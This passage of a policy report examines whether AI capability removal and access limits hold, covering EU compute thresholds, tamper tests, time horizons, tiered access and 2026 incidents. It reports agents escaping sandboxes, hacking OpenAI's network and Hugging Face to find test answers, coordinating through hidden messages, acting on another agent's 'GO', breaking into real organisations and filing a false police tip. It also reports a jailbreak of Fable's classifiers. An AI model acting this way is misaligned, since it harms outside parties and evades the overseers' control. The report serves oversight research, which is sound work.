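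European law uses a much larger figure to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. A provider has to document the model and meet other duties, although for a modifier these cover only the change. The table sets this figure beside the cost of actual changes:

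| Change | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|
| Undoing filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model | 0.0005% |
| Undoing filtering and suppression in the same model | 0.01% |
| The attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted | 0.055% |
| Giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model DeepSeek's reasoning ability | Less than 0.13% |
| EU threshold for counting as a provider | 33% |

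Someone could use 600 times as much compute as O'Brien and colleagues did and still fall short of the EU threshold, which is a third of the original model's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk.

The threshold is a reasonable way to spare the many companies that make small adjustments from a provider's paperwork. It was never meant to cover people who restore dangerous abilities, and the duties apply only to those who put models on the market, so a person who alters a model for private use would have none. Sanders and Casar's bill has no numerical threshold and instead covers systems that "can easily be modified". A court would probably consider a $200 change easy.

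### Evidence that a removal lasts

The best way to test whether an ability has been removed is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that never had it. If the first model takes as long to relearn the ability as the second takes to learn it, there is little left to recover. Lee and colleagues used this comparison, but for a frontier model it would mean paying for a second full training run.

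A less demanding test would measure how much effort a removal can withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to safes, which may be rated to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model could specify the attacker's compute, skill and access to data, and report the result of the best attack instead of the average. *TamperBench* (2026) makes a start by running the same nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, so developers can no longer choose the attacks that suit their own defence.

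How much compute should a removal withstand? Under the draft treaty, 16 H100s are the most that anyone could own without declaring them, and they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If a removal from Llama 3.1 405B had to hold out that long, it would need to resist:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 2.6% of the original compute

That is 47 times the share that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The same 16 chips would finish the attack in about 15 days at their 0.055%, and in under three days at the 0.01% that undid Glarou and Jaggi's suppression.

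Researchers could test whether larger models come closer to this standard by training two 70-billion-parameter models, one on filtered data and one on the full dataset, for about $1 million. Training one such model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $500,000 at $3 an hour for an H100 and the chip speed assumed in the treaty. Each attack using 2.6% of the original compute would cost another $13,000, so they could afford to repeat it many times and let rival teams try. They should measure performance on factual questions and practical tasks as well as text prediction, with and without reference material in the prompt.

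If restoring the filtered knowledge took the full 2.6%, a regulator could reasonably treat filtering as a lasting limit on what the model knows in that field. If the share needed kept shrinking as models grew, as it did for filtering alone in the small models, developers would have to assume that anyone who downloads a large model can eventually restore the filtered knowledge.

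## Whether limits on autonomy and access hold in use

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can prevent people from using an ability without removing it from the model. It can restrict what the model connects to, what the model may do there, and what each user may ask for. In 2026, however, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits that people thought they had set.

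### Affordances and permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines terms for these limits. An affordance is a resource or opportunity a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to run code. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. For example, a system with access to a social media site may be permitted to read posts but not to write them. The playbook also considers the deployment context, meaning what a system is used for and where. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents takes a much smaller risk than one that uses it to choose targets.

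Stix and colleagues focus on these outside factors because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each is dangerous. Limiting access avoids these questions because whoever sets the limit only has to list what the job requires and grant nothing more. Security engineers call this rule least privilege.

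Suppose a small firm uses one model to handle its suppliers' invoices:

| Role | Affordances | Permissions | Result of a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A chat window | Answer questions about invoices that staff paste in | Staff get bad advice, which they can ignore |
| Assistant | The firm's inbox and accounts software | Read invoices and draft payments, which a manager releases | The manager sees a wrong payment and may miss it |
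| Agent | The same, plus a bank login | Pay up to $2,000 a day without asking | The money goes to the wrong person |

The weights are the same in every row. If the bank itself refuses payments above the limit, and a manager checks the account once a week, the most that the firm can lose through it between checks is:

7 × $2,000 = $14,000

This figure doesn't depend on how capable the model is, which is the main appeal of such limits. But it covers only the bank account. An agent that can send email might also order goods worth far more than $14,000, so Stix and colleagues advise reviewing every action that an affordance makes possible.

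Some expect limits on autonomy and access to weaken over time. Wider access makes a system more useful, so its owners will want to grant it. Gwern made a similar argument about agents. A very capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

### What a scaffold adds

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most people used it by typing questions into a chat window. About two weeks later, a programmer published AutoGPT, a free scaffold that gave the model a goal and prompted it for the next step. The scaffold carried out that step, such as searching the web or saving a file, then returned the result to the model and prompted it again. On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, this moved the user from operator to something close to observer, although OpenAI had not changed the model.

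AutoGPT's high grade was a poor measure of what it could finish, because GPT-4 often lost track of longer jobs. The personal agents of 2026 use much the same loop but with far better models, and customers connect them to their own email and payment accounts. A regulator who looked only at the scaffold would give both generations similar grades and miss most of the difference in risk.

Scaffolds can also restrain a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while it works on hacking problems. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs inside ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A certificate based on that version would be very weak evidence of how the same model behaves in another scaffold.

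### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone is the time horizon, which AISI used in its hacking tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and the figures below use 50%. A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. The agent tends to work several times as fast.

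METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model a suitable scaffold and runs it six times on each task, and people review any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

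Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
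| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Over 16 hours |

The 50-minute figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the 16-hour figure from a later version of it. The increase is a little over four doublings, or one about every three and a half months. METR had earlier found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

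The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond that length. In November it published a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The longer tasks don't make the measure more general. METR's update also included work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

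### Could a law forbid tasks longer than a day?

A legislator might try to set a ceiling by banning any model whose time horizon exceeds one working day. Mythos Preview's horizon was already twice that long in April. The rule would also need to specify a success rate and a field of work. If k is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would still complete one in six 40-hour tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model could be over the limit in programming and far below it in law.

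The legislator could instead let people use any model but forbid them to give it a task longer than a day. But METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many workers. If the law used METR's definition, a company could have an agent do half a year of human work, as long as each separate task took no more than a day.

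METR's long tasks are harder to split. Its typical example is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. But a scaffold can save notes at the end of one session and start the next session from them. Suppose a company divides a week's work into five one-day parts, the model has a 50% chance of completing each, and a reliable test lets it try each part up to three times:

chance of completing one part = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

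chance of completing all five = 0.875⁵ ≈ 51%

A model with a legal one-day horizon would then succeed at a week-long job about half the time. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because repeated attempts at a task tend to fail for the same reason. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third, so retrying would help only with the rest.

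A limit on session length would be easier to enforce. An agent's passwords could expire after eight hours, and a person would have to read what it had done before renewing them. Server logs would show whether this happened. However, an agent that works five times as fast as a person can do a week's work in eight hours, and the reviewer would have to understand all of it.

### One model with two levels of access

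Anthropic has tried limiting access by customer and by subject. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Experts disagreed about how far its hacking ability exceeded that of rival models. On 9 June Anthropic released two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, built on the same underlying model. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use.

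Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. They pass some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

Anthropic also limited help with AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people should know when a tool's answers are being weakened. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on deeplearning.ai, describes a visible version of this limit, in which users who ask about building advanced AI get a message that the weaker model is answering.

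These safeguards faced their first serious test within days, when Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using either product. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier works in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. The company says it's probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks.

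The suspension shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone. But the tiers only restrict customers' access and don't make the model less capable. Mythos 5's partners and the evaluators who test it without safeguards can use most of its hacking ability, and anyone who stole the weights could use all of it. The tiers therefore defend against misuse, but they would not make a superintelligent model legal under a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, which would ban the system itself.

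### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking problems, on computers isolated from the internet. The models got around the isolation, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test. Agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Of the problems they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

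Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because it had no authority to attack an outside company, but continued after a different agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.

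The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

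The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

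In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes smaller cases in which models submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on data and tools, sometimes on government websites, with minimal effects. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Removing the model's permission to submit forms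 would have prevented this, but no plausible capability ceiling would have, because Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's weaker models.

Both companies tightened their controls. OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly and now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it happens and end the run. Anthropic also asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default and to check this before every test, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

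### Instructions and barriers

Defenders of access limits can reply that most of these failures involved no real limit. A sentence in a prompt asks a model to behave in a certain way, while a disconnected network or a bank's payment cap works whatever the model does. The incidents partly support them:

| Incident | What was supposed to keep the model within bounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | A closed internet connection | The connection was open |
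| AI Security Institute's test | The scope of the exercise | Internet access was on, and the model went beyond the scope |
| False police tip | The model's own judgement | The model could submit a real form |
| OpenAI's break-in | Isolated computers | The models found unknown flaws in the isolation |

A working barrier would have stopped Anthropic's four break-ins, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. Falsely telling the models that they had no internet access probably made things worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

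OpenAI's incident is the strongest evidence against relying on barriers. The company had tested the isolation, but the computers still needed a service that could fetch software from outside, and the models got out through it. Almost any useful agent needs some such connection. A barrier also has to withstand the hacking ability of the model behind it, so one that held last year may fail against a newer model. This is a good reason to combine the two kinds of limit, because a ceiling on hacking ability would help protect the barriers that restrict everything else.

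Barriers are stronger when the agent cannot reach or imitate whatever grants permission. If a bank had required a code from the manager's phone, the agent that accepted "GO" from another agent could not have supplied the code itself, though it might still have persuaded the manager to approve the payment.

Instructions are a useful additional layer, though they can't guarantee anything. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction came partly from them. But if such a reduction cut failures from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company with 10 million runs a month would still have 100 failures a month.

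In the break-ins and the AI Security Institute's test, the models ran with reduced safeguards because evaluators wanted to measure their full hacking ability. This is a problem for capability ceilings, because a regulator enforcing one would need to run such tests regularly on the models most likely to escape from them.

Researchers could measure how much barriers add by giving the same agent the same tasks with instructions alone, barriers alone and both, inside a second isolated network. To be 95% confident that a combination fails less than once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A large company could do this many, since Anthropic's first review covered more than four times that number. The researchers would also need a reliable way to detect failures, because that review missed the January break-in.
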